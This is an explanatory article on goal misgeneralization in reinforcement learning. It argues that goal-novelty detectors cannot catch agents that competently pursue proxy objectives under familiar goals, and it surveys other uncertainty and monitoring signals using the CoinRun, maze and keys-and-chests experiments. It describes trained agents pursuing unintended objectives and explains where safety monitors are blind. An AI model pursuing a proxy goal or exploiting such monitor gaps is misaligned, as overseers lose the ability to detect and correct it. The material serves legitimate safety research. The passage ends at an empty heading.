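# Goal misgeneralization under familiar goals: why goal-novelty detectors miss it and which uncertainty signals could catch it

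## Goals as inputs, wrong objectives and novelty alarms

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to an objective its designers did not intend. Most experiments on it come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and learns to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Suppose a designer tells an agent in a video game to fetch the coin. The agent received the same instruction thousands of times in training, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. This time the coin is halfway along. The agent gets past the obstacles and enemies as well as it did in training, but it runs past the coin to the wall.

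Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed this behaviour in the game CoinRun. Their agents received only the screen image, with no instruction, so the version with an instruction is a thought experiment based on their result. An agent that takes its goal as an input can be given a safeguard called a goal-novelty detector, which raises an alarm when the goal input looks unlike the goals seen in training. In the thought experiment, "Fetch the coin" looks exactly like those goals, so the detector raises no alarm while the agent competently does the wrong thing. Some other measurable quantity might have given warning, but explaining which one requires some terms from reinforcement learning and statistics.

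### Policies that take a goal

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. An ordinary agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, the situation as the agent receives it. A goal-conditioned agent's policy, π(a|s,g), also takes as input a goal g, which may be a target state, a vector of numbers or an instruction. The agent can therefore act differently in the same state when given a different goal.

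Pushing a box across a table is an everyday case. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to do it. The state held the angles and velocities of the joints and the positions of the objects, and g was the point where the box should end up. The reward was −1 for every step on which the box was still outside a small tolerance of that point, and 0 otherwise. Each goal thus brings its own reward function, r_g. The value function adds up what the policy can expect to earn under it:

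V(s,g) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

The expectation E averages over the policy's possible actions and the environment's possible responses, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ close to 1, V(s,g) in the box task is roughly minus the number of steps left. When the box is ten steps from its target, the value is about −10. Moving the target next to the box raises the value, though nothing on the table has changed. One network can estimate V for all goals, an idea that Andrychowicz and colleagues took from 2015 work by Schaul and colleagues.

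The notation does not guarantee that the trained network uses g as the designer meant it. The designer scores behaviour with r_g, but the policy is whatever function training produced. If running to the wall earned full reward every time g was "coin", a network that maps "coin" to "run right" earned the same reward in training as one that maps it to "go where the coin is".

### Familiar parts, unfamiliar combinations

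In the training scheme that Andrychowicz and colleagues describe, each episode begins with a draw of a starting state and a goal from a joint distribution p(s₀,g), and the goal then stays fixed. Over the whole of training there is a joint distribution p(s,g) of states and goals that occurred together, and from it follow the two marginal distributions: p(g), how often each goal came up regardless of state, and p(s), how often each state came up regardless of goal. The marginals do not determine the joint. Imagine a household robot that trains for 1,000 episodes, always fetching cups from the kitchen and books from the study:

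| Goal | Kitchen | Study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Book | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Now someone asks it for a cup in the study. The goal made up half of training and so did the room, but the two never occurred together. If goals and rooms had been independent, the combination would have made up a quarter of training. State novelty, which measures how much the current state differs from the training states, is low here, but pair novelty, which measures how rare this goal was together with this state, is as high as it can be.

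Designers can remove some of this dependence by drawing goals and starting states separately. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each its own distribution. Even then, goals and states are independent only at the first step, because the agent moves towards its goal and so visits different states under different goals.

The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and its density at an input measures how concentrated probability is around that input. A goal can be inside the support and still be rare. Engineers have only a finite sample of training data, so their detectors usually estimate the density and treat an input as unfamiliar if its estimated density is below a cut-off. Kernel density estimation estimates the density by placing a small bump on every training point and adding the bumps up.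 A new point x gets the score −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the estimated density, so the score is higher when there is less training data near x. A goal g is familiar if it lies where the training goals were dense.

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution an agent trained on and the one it meets in use. It can leave the marginals, the distributions of each variable taken alone, unchanged. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built two such faults into a benchmark based on a simulated lunar lander. In one, they shuffled the readings of chosen sensors across time, so that each sensor kept its usual range of values but the combinations stopped making physical sense. In the other, they replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Because each delayed reading is ordinary, they write that detectors that look only at how common a state is "remain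 blind" to the delay. These faults affect sensor data rather than goals, but the cup in the study is also an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts.

### Competence aimed at the wrong objective

The intended objective is what the training reward was meant to make the agent pursue. A proxy objective is a different objective that also earned high reward in training but later calls for different behavior. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues such an unintended objective in new conditions. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the goal the designer supplies is an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, second *International AI Safety Report*). An agent that exploits a misspecified reward function therefore scores well on it, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on a correct one.

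*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a proxy and the intended objective diverge. A level of a game is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective, so training on it can never count against the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended objective by more than a chosen margin C. Suppose a fraction α of training levels and a fraction β of later levels are distinguishing, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If one level in a hundred is distinguishing, that is at most 0.01, which a training run that stops slightly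 short of the optimum may never correct. On the later levels, the same policy's average loss can exceed βC. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not whether training will find it.

An agent may also fail in a new setting because its skills no longer work there, which is called capability failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both this and goal misgeneralization in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently and accumulated negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so competence made the result worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann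 (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why this happens in general, using an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, a better world model lets the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome.

To tell goal misgeneralization from capability failure by behaviour alone, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent took. One is that it came from a goal-seeking agent, averaged over many possible goals, and the other is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. If reward is low and the agent explanation fits better, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to where the goal used to be got a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route, and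 got stuck when its starting point moved, got 0.07. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring the ability out. An agent might run past the coin because it can't recognise one away from the wall and would need long retraining to learn to. That could count as goal misgeneralization under the first definition but as a capability failure under the second.

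More recent evidence suggests that agents do not generally flounder outside their training conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, most of which they had never seen together. For each agent, they fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had stable preferences that their rewards had not specified. They did not take a goal as input either, so the result applies to goal-conditioned agents only by analogy.

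Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise agents tend to memorise action sequences that break when anything changes, which is a capability failure. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective across training but correlate much less, or negatively, in the new environment. These conditions are "by no means sufficient", since an agent may meet both and still have learned the intended objective. Which objective it learns depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that rest on simpler features or give reward more often than the real objective. Neither condition concerns the novelty of the goal input, so both can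 hold for an instruction the agent has had since the start of training.

### Uncertainty, abstention and the scoring of alarms

An agent that could register its own ignorance of the intended objective would have grounds to hold back. Statisticians separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world: no amount of study improves on 50% for the toss of a fair coin, the example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Write Y for the outcome to predict, D for the data so far and J for the unknown fact that governs the outcome. Then, on average over datasets,

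H(Y|D) = H(Y|J,D) + I(J;Y|D)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. H(Y|J,D) is aleatoric, because it remains even for someone who knows J. The mutual information I(J;Y|D) is epistemic: it is the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbooks often describe it as the kind that more data removes. In his example, J is a hidden bit, all training data come from a region where J has no effect, and the model must predict an answer in another region, where the answer is J. The epistemic uncertainty stays at one full bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation from the other region removes it. If the training data are noisy and a fraction η of them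 come from the other region, n samples are of almost no use until n is on the order of 1/η.

The coin case has the same structure, with J being whether the reward was for reaching the coin or the wall. A million more levels with the coin at the wall would not determine J, but one rewarded level with the coin elsewhere can. Young's proof concerns an ideal reasoner that keeps track of what it does not know, whereas a trained policy is a single function that may run to the wall without any internal sign that J is unknown. A monitor could instead try to measure objective disagreement, which is how much the objectives that fit the training data differ in the behaviour they recommend in the present situation.

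The agent uses any of these signals to trigger abstention, in which it stops, switches to a safe fallback or asks for help instead of acting on its learned policy. The ask-for-help percentage is how often the agent hands control to a supervisor. It means little without its unit, because asking on 5% of steps and asking in 5% of episodes place very different burdens on the supervisor.

A detector scores each situation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of genuine cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for most of their detectors at a high percentile of the scores on clean data. At the 99th percentile, one clean step in a hundred raises an alarm. A harmless episode of 500 steps, the cap in their benchmark, would therefore have five false alarms on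 average, and if steps were independent, more than 99% of such episodes would have at least one. Mittag and colleagues also record the delay between the start of a fault and the alarm, which matters because an alarm can't help if it comes after the agent has run past a coin.

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, but papers differ on which cases count as positives. Mittag and colleagues count the abnormal cases, so their rate is the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of abnormal ones. The survey *Out-of-Distribution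 Detection* (2024) counts familiar inputs, so its rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

An AUROC also depends on both the detector and the kind of shift. A detector that predicts the next state and uses its prediction error as the score averaged 0.874 over the nine faults in the lunar-lander benchmark, the best of eight detectors. In one group of tests in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a detector of the same type got 0.51, no better than guessing. In the lunar-lander benchmark, none of the eight averaged more than 0.697 on delayed readings, but a detector that summarises short windows of time got 0.999 on shuffled readings, although both faults keep each sensor's values intact. For goal misgeneralization, the genuine cases have to be distinguishing situations in which the agent is pursuing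 the proxy, so a high AUROC for telling strange goals from familiar ones doesn't measure how well a detector catches it.

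## What a goal-novelty detector measures and what it cannot register

An engineer can build a goal-novelty detector from a record of the training goals alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the training goals and set some of them aside.
2. Use the rest to fit a score d(g) that is higher for goals unlike them.
3. Compute d for the goals set aside, and choose a threshold t that a fraction α of them exceed. (Here α is a false-alarm rate, not a share of training levels as before.)
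4. When a new goal arrives, compute d(g). If it is above t, the agent abstains. Otherwise the policy receives the goal and acts.

With α = 5% and 1,000 goals set aside, t falls between the 50th and 51st highest scores, so about one ordinary goal in twenty raises a false alarm. Step 3 must use different goals from step 2, because a score such as the distance to the nearest training goal is zero for every goal used to fit it.

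The collection in step 1 should cover every goal the policy trained on, including goals created by relabelling, the technique behind Hindsight Experience Replay. When a robot pushes a box to the wrong place, the training program stores the attempt again as if that place had been the goal. The agent therefore trains on goals that nobody requested, and a detector fitted only to requested goals would flag them as novel.

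For step 2, the simplest scores are geometric. If goals are points on a table, d(g) can be the distance from g to the nearest training goal. A density score such as −log p̂(g) also accounts for how many training goals lie nearby. When goals are images or sentences, distances between raw inputs mean little, so engineers usually compare features, the internal numbers a network computes from its input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that this measures whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it came from the training distribution. If a network computes nearly the same features for a cup and a bowl, the distance between them can't show that "bowl" is a new goal.

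Another option is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so the spread of the outputs can serve as the score. In tests on changed environments, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that ensembles reliably detected the change, but that concrete dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, failed to detect it.

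### A score from the spread of value networks

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, computed an ensemble score of this kind for goals. They work on offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try anything out for itself. Their method, GOAT, trains N = 5 value networks. Network i estimates the return Qᵢ from taking the policy's action in state s under goal g, V(s,g) is the average of the five estimates, and the spread is their standard deviation:

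Std(s,g) = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, π(s,g), g) − V(s,g))² ]

This spread depends on both state and goal, but it becomes a score for goals alone if s stays fixed. To check whether the spread tracks density, Yang and colleagues fixed the state at the origin of a two-dimensional task and computed the spread for goals on a 21-by-21 grid. The spread was smaller where the dataset contained more achieved goals, as it should be if the networks disagree most about rare goals. The evidence is one plot of a very simple task, although they also cite an earlier result that such a spread is roughly proportional to the reciprocal of density in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

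GOAT uses the spread as a training weight and never abstains. The weight is scaled so that the rarest combinations of state and goal count up to twice as much as the most common. Yang and colleagues tested GOAT on 26 tasks in which a simulated robot arm or hand has to reach a position or move an object to one, with 200 random goals per task and five training runs. The average success rate was 90.3% on the nine tasks that matched the training data and 67.9% on the 17 that did not. Adding the weight accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the 67.9%. Larger ensembles didn't always do better. On the 17 unmatched tasks, two networks gave 64.0%, five gave 67.9% and seven gave 65.3%. An engineer could turn the spread into a detector just by putting a threshold on Std(s₀,g) at a fixed starting state s₀. Yang and colleagues did not try this, so its detection rate is unknown.

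Earlier work suggests that the spread may not measure novelty alone. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) used the same kind of spread to choose which goals an agent should practise next, and *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) also selects practice goals by the variance of value estimates from the initial state. In the 2020 paper's mazes, the spread was highest for goals at the edge of what the agent could currently reach. It was low for goals that were much too hard, because the networks all gave them a low value. This is compatible with the spread tracking novelty if the agent has tried the hard goals many times and failed, since the networks then have plenty of data on them. But a detector based on the spread could let through a goal that the agent cannot reach if all five networks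 predict failure with similar values. A density score doesn't have this problem.

### Where a goal alarm helps

A goal score is available before the agent takes its first action, so an alarm comes in time to prevent any harm. The score is most useful when the goal was missing from training, which can happen by accident. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes an agent that planned its route through a grid of four rooms by simulating the results of its actions. Training episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started from the goal square. The trained model placed that square 10.5 cells from its true position, compared with an error of about 0.005 cells for all the others. No simulated route could end at the goal, and the success rate was 0.00. All the usual measures of the model's accuracy looked perfect because they used data in which the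 goal square didn't occur. Letting the agent walk through the goal during data collection raised the success rate to 1.00. Comparing the goal with the recorded starting states would have exposed the gap before the first attempt.

More recent work on goal-conditioned agents uses novelty scores in planning as well as in training. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise states that belong to the dataset, using points between and beyond pairs of recorded states as examples of states outside it. In mazes, the classifier learned to separate the corridors from the walls, and it keeps the planner's waypoints inside the corridors. Without it, many waypoints drifted out of the maze and the planner produced routes through places the agent couldn't go. Goals in these tasks are positions,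 so the classifier could also score an incoming goal, but the method adds the user's goal to its map without checking it. Kobanda and colleagues tested the method only on mazes with a point-like agent.

*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) takes a different approach to unfamiliar goals by trying to make the agent better at them. It proposes an encoding that keeps what the policy needs to reach a goal and discards the rest as noise. A detector that used this encoding would have no basis for flagging a goal whose only novelty was noise.

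Novelty is also a poor guide to whether the agent can reach a goal. *SUN* (2026) proposes a method for choosing goals to explore and proves that the method's score is zero for any goal that no policy can reach from the current state. A score based on novelty alone is highest for such goals if the agent has never visited them. That is a fault in exploration but suits an alarm, since the agent should decline an impossible request. However, unvisited goals that the agent could easily reach get the same high score, so the alarm would flag them too. *SUN* distinguishes the two by using V(s,g), which depends on the state as well as the goal.

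An agent that abstains therefore gives up some successes even when the goal really is new. In 13 of the 17 unmatched tasks in the robot benchmark, the goal was outside the training region. GOAT averages 65.8% success on those 13, so an agent that refused all of them would give up about two successes for every failure it avoided.

### Why the alarm rate stays at α

Now suppose that the goals stay the same and something else changes. Let q(s,g) be the joint distribution of states and goals in use, as p(s,g) is in training. The notation 1[d(g) > t] stands for 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The probability of an alarm in use is

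P(alarm) = Σ q(s,g) · 1[d(g) > t] = Σ q(g) · 1[d(g) > t]

where the first sum runs over states and goals and the second over goals only. The states drop out because d doesn't depend on them. If the goals arrive as they did in training, then q(g) = p(g), and the result is the alarm rate that the engineer chose in step 3:

P(alarm) = Σ p(g) · 1[d(g) > t] = α

The coin can move, the rooms can swap contents, and the expected alarm rate is still α. For continuous goals, integrals replace the sums.

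If failures are also independent of the goal, meaning that the agent is as likely to fail under one goal as under another, then knowing that an episode failed gives no information about d(g). The detection rate is

P(alarm | failure) = P(alarm) = α

and the false-alarm rate among successful episodes is α too. This holds at every threshold, so the scores of failed and successful episodes have the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5.

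A better score d(g) doesn't help because, by the data-processing inequality, no function of g can carry more information about failure than g does, and here g carries none. Formally, I(F; d(g)) ≤ I(F; g) = 0, where F is whether the episode fails.

Suppose a goal-conditioned agent runs 1,000 episodes with α = 5% and pursues a proxy in 600 of them. The expected counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
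|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| No failure | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 30 failures and misses 570. Of its 50 alarms, 60% are correct, but episodes without an alarm fail at the same rate. Lowering the threshold until α = 50% would catch 300 failures and also stop 200 of the 400 harmless episodes. Stopping half the episodes at random would have the same expected result.

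The coin thought experiment is even simpler. If the goal is "coin" in every episode, d(g) is always the same, so the detector stops either every episode or none.

These are deductions, and no experiment here put a goal-novelty detector on an agent that misgeneralizes. The robot benchmark does show how much can go wrong while the goal stays familiar. In four of its task groups, Yang and colleagues moved the object's starting position out of the training region but kept the target inside it, and in a separate task did the reverse. GOAT's success rates, in per cent, were:

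| Task group | Both familiar | Only start changed | Only goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, left and right | 95.9 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Push, near and far | 92.0 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Pick, left and right | 97.3 | 93.9 | 88.6 |
| Slide, left and right | 79.0 | 59.0 | 41.3 |
| Average | 91.1 | 74.6 | 67.4 |

Changing only the start lowered the success rate by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 23.7 for changing only the goal. In the first push task, changing the start raised the expected failures in 200 attempts from about 8 to 48. If the targets followed the training distribution, a goal-novelty detector with α = 5% would raise about ten alarms whether or not the start changed. Success rates do not show why the robot failed. It may have been unable to push from the other side, which would be capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization, but the argument about the alarms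 applies to both.

### When failures or requests favour certain goals

The detection rate can rise above α if failures are more common under the goals that the detector flags. As long as the overall mix of goals is unchanged,

P(alarm | failure) = α × (failure rate among flagged goals) / (overall failure rate)

The concentration of failures under flagged goals can't help much when 600 of 1,000 episodes fail. The detector flags only 50 episodes, so even if all of them fail, it misses 550 failures and its detection rate is 5% × 1/0.6, or about 8.3%. Concentration matters far more when failures are rare. If there are 40 failures and all of them occur under the flagged goals, the same detector catches every one with ten false alarms, and its AUROC is about 0.99 or higher.

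Failures can also be concentrated under the most common goals. The detection rate is then below α, and the AUROC can fall below 0.5. There is some reason to expect this with goal misgeneralization, because it requires competence, and an agent is usually most competent at the goals it has practised most. Under a rare goal, it may fail by getting stuck instead. Which pattern prevails in a given system has to be measured.

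The alarm rate changes when the mix of familiar goals changes. Suppose the goals that the detector flags made up 5% of training but make up 20% of requests in use. The detector then raises 200 alarms in 1,000 episodes. If 60% of episodes fail regardless of the goal, it catches 120 of the 600 failures, four times as many as before, but it also stops 80 of the 400 harmless episodes. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 20%, so the AUROC is still 0.5. The extra alarms are good evidence that users are asking for different things, but they don't help identify which episodes will fail. If requests shift towards the most common goals instead, alarms become rarer and may stop.

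### Which detectors can respond to which change

A state-goal pair can't be more common than its state or its goal, so the pair is unfamiliar whenever either one is. That leaves five possible combinations, listed in the first five rows of the table below.

A change in how the world responds to actions needs a sixth row, because it can leave the goal, the current state and the pair all familiar. Detectors for such changes examine transitions from one state to the next. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how strongly two fitted models support a transition and its reversal. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' *GOPlan* (2023), several models predict the next state, and the method discards imagined training episodes in which the predictions differ too much at any step. Those models receive a state and an action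 but no goal, so their disagreement does not measure goal novelty.

The last row covers a coin in a new place when the detector's features don't record the coin's position, so the goal, the state and the pair all get ordinary scores. If the features do record it, the case belongs in the third row. Objective disagreement doesn't depend on novelty and can respond in any row with a distinguishing situation. In the table, "can respond" means only that the relevant change affects the detector's input, not that the detector will catch it.

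| Goal | State | Pair | Example | Detectors that can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Coin beside the wall, as in training | None, and none is needed |
| Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Cup requested in the study | Pair novelty |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Box starts outside the training region, target inside it | State novelty, pair novelty |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Box starts inside the training region, target outside it | Goal novelty, pair novelty |
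| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Box and target both outside the training region | Goal, state and pair novelty |
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | A motor fault changes what an action does | Detectors that use transitions |
| Familiar | Familiar by its features | Familiar by its features | Coin away from the wall, with features that omit its position | Objective disagreement |

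## Failures in which the task stayed the same: CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in four experiments with modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. They trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward that matched the intended objective. They then tested the agents on levels with one feature changed and the task kept the same. The agents received only the screen image, so to work out how a goal-novelty detector would have responded, this section assumes that each agent also received a goal input, such as "coin", that was the same in every episode. The detector readings given here are inferred from that assumption rather than measured.

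### A coin and a piece of cheese in new places

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin always lay beside the right-hand wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the episode, and nothing for anything else. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random spot within the agent's reach, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the visible coin more often than that, which suggests that seeing the coin had some effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, the reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not, so their agents seem to have collected coins only by accident.

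"Go right" and "go to the wall" gave the same result in all these levels, so the first test could not show which one the agent had learned. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and continued through it to the right every time. The policy's proxy was therefore closer to "move right", although the value estimates from the same training run were highest at the wall.

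In slides for the paper, Langosco and colleagues compare this failure with a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the image. The goal would have been "coin" in both failures and in every successful episode, so a goal-novelty detector would have given them all the same score.

The first maze experiment, Maze I, replaces the coin with a piece of cheese and the runner with a mouse. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, so agents can learn a proxy even if it sometimes fails in training. The instruction "cheese" would have been equally familiar in training and in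 testing.

### A yellow gem and a red line

In both of those experiments the agent relied on a place instead of an object. The second maze experiment, Maze II, removes that option by putting the target, a yellow diagonal line, at a random position in every training maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to match either the colour or the shape. Langosco and colleagues report that it occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. If the instruction had been "line", it would have been the same in the test as in training, so the detector would have raised no alarm.

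Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a possible flaw in this comparison. The game shrinks its image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. Shrinking made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth, so an agent may have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. The gem and the training line were also slightly different yellows.

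To rule this out, they built a simpler version with pure colours and small mazes without dead ends, so that the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, here, the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. Most remained competent, and a trained agent typically needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Most also still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility does not explain the preference.

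### Keys that were worth collecting until they were plentiful

The fourth experiment involves a proxy that was useful in training but never perfect. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests, and it picks up a key by touching it. Touching a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, but picking up keys earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

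In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests remained unopened. An agent that treated keys only as a means of opening chests would have no reason to do this.

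A simplified example shows why training did little to prevent this behaviour. Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests, and a test maze has 6 keys and 3 chests, so the agent can open 3 chests in either. Picking up a key or opening a chest takes one step. Each chest opened earns a reward of 1, which is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ if it comes on step n.

| Order of actions | Steps on which chests open | Return |
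|---|---|---|
| Alternate between keys and chests | 2, 4, 6 | 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 = 2.00 |
| Take all 3 keys first (training) | 4, 5, 6 | 0.66 + 0.59 + 0.53 = 1.78 |
| Take all 6 keys first (test) | 7, 8, 9 | 0.48 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 1.30 |

Taking all the keys first gives a return 11% below the best possible in training and 35% below it in the test. The actual agent opened some chests along the way. Suppose it opens two chests as early as possible and then collects every remaining key before it opens the third. In training this doesn't lower the return, since the agent needs the third key for the third chest anyway. In the test, the same behaviour delays the last chest from step 6 to step 9, and the return falls to 1.85.

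The discount of 0.9 exaggerates the effect of delay. Langosco and colleagues used 0.999, which reduces the loss from taking all the keys first to about 0.1% in training and 0.4% in the test. The longer walks between objects in real mazes would raise both figures, but training probably still discouraged hoarding keys only weakly. In the test, an agent loses far more by chasing the keys in its inventory and leaving chests unopened than by opening the chests late.

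Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests game with 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests afterwards, and their agents misgeneralized too. They describe the training mazes as only approximately non-distinguishing, because a policy that values keys for their own sake picks them up earlier than it should, though it still goes on to open chests.

An instruction to open chests would be familiar in all of these mazes, as are the keys and chests themselves. Only the ratio of keys to chests is new, and a detector that examines just the goal cannot detect it.

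### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

Langosco and colleagues tell goal misgeneralization from capability failure by comparing an agent with a device as the source of a path. This test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can describe the same system by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. People usually find the first description more helpful for planets and the second for animals. *Agents and Devices* uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, how probable each description is.

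Langosco and colleagues applied the test to paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. For a path τ, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List the possible objectives. Each is to reach a particular square, and all are equally probable at the start.
2. For each objective R, calculate how probable the path is if the walker usually takes the best move towards that square but makes a random move with probability ε. Average the result over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
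3. Average over the objectives to get the probability of the path under the agent explanation, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), where η(R) is the starting probability of R.
4. Do the same for devices to get p_dev(τ). A device here registers only what is in the square ahead (nothing, a wall, the start or the goal) and has a fixed move for each case.
5. If the two explanations started out equally probable, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

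The results for four kinds of path were as follows. A lower value of −log p means a more probable path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, walker reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walker goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, walker wanders at random unless it meets its memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
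| Goal moved, walker reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test gives odds of thousands to one that the misgeneralizing path came from an agent, and about fourteen to one that the capability failure did not. However, the walker that reached the moved goal also scored 0.9999. The test measures whether behaviour is directed at some goal, and only the low reward shows that the goal is the wrong one. An alarm based on this probability alone could catch an agent that had lost its skills, but not one that was using them to pursue a proxy goal.

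Langosco and colleagues generated the paths behind these numbers with simple rules rather than trained agents, and they wrote the misgeneralizing rule to imitate what their agents had done in the maze experiments. The result therefore supports their definition on clear-cut cases, but the evidence that the trained agents were goal-directed is that they played skilfully and ended up in the wrong place.

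The result also depends on which devices the test includes. One device moves right whenever the square ahead is empty, so it runs straight to the right without having a goal. A pure "move right" proxy, like the one in CoinRun, would therefore be harder to identify as a goal than reaching a particular square.

The same calculation can estimate which square the walker is heading for. With a goal-conditioned agent, a monitor could compare that square with the one requested. It could not detect a mismatch while the routes to both squares were the same, which in CoinRun means until the agent reached the coin.

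### What a constant goal leaves out

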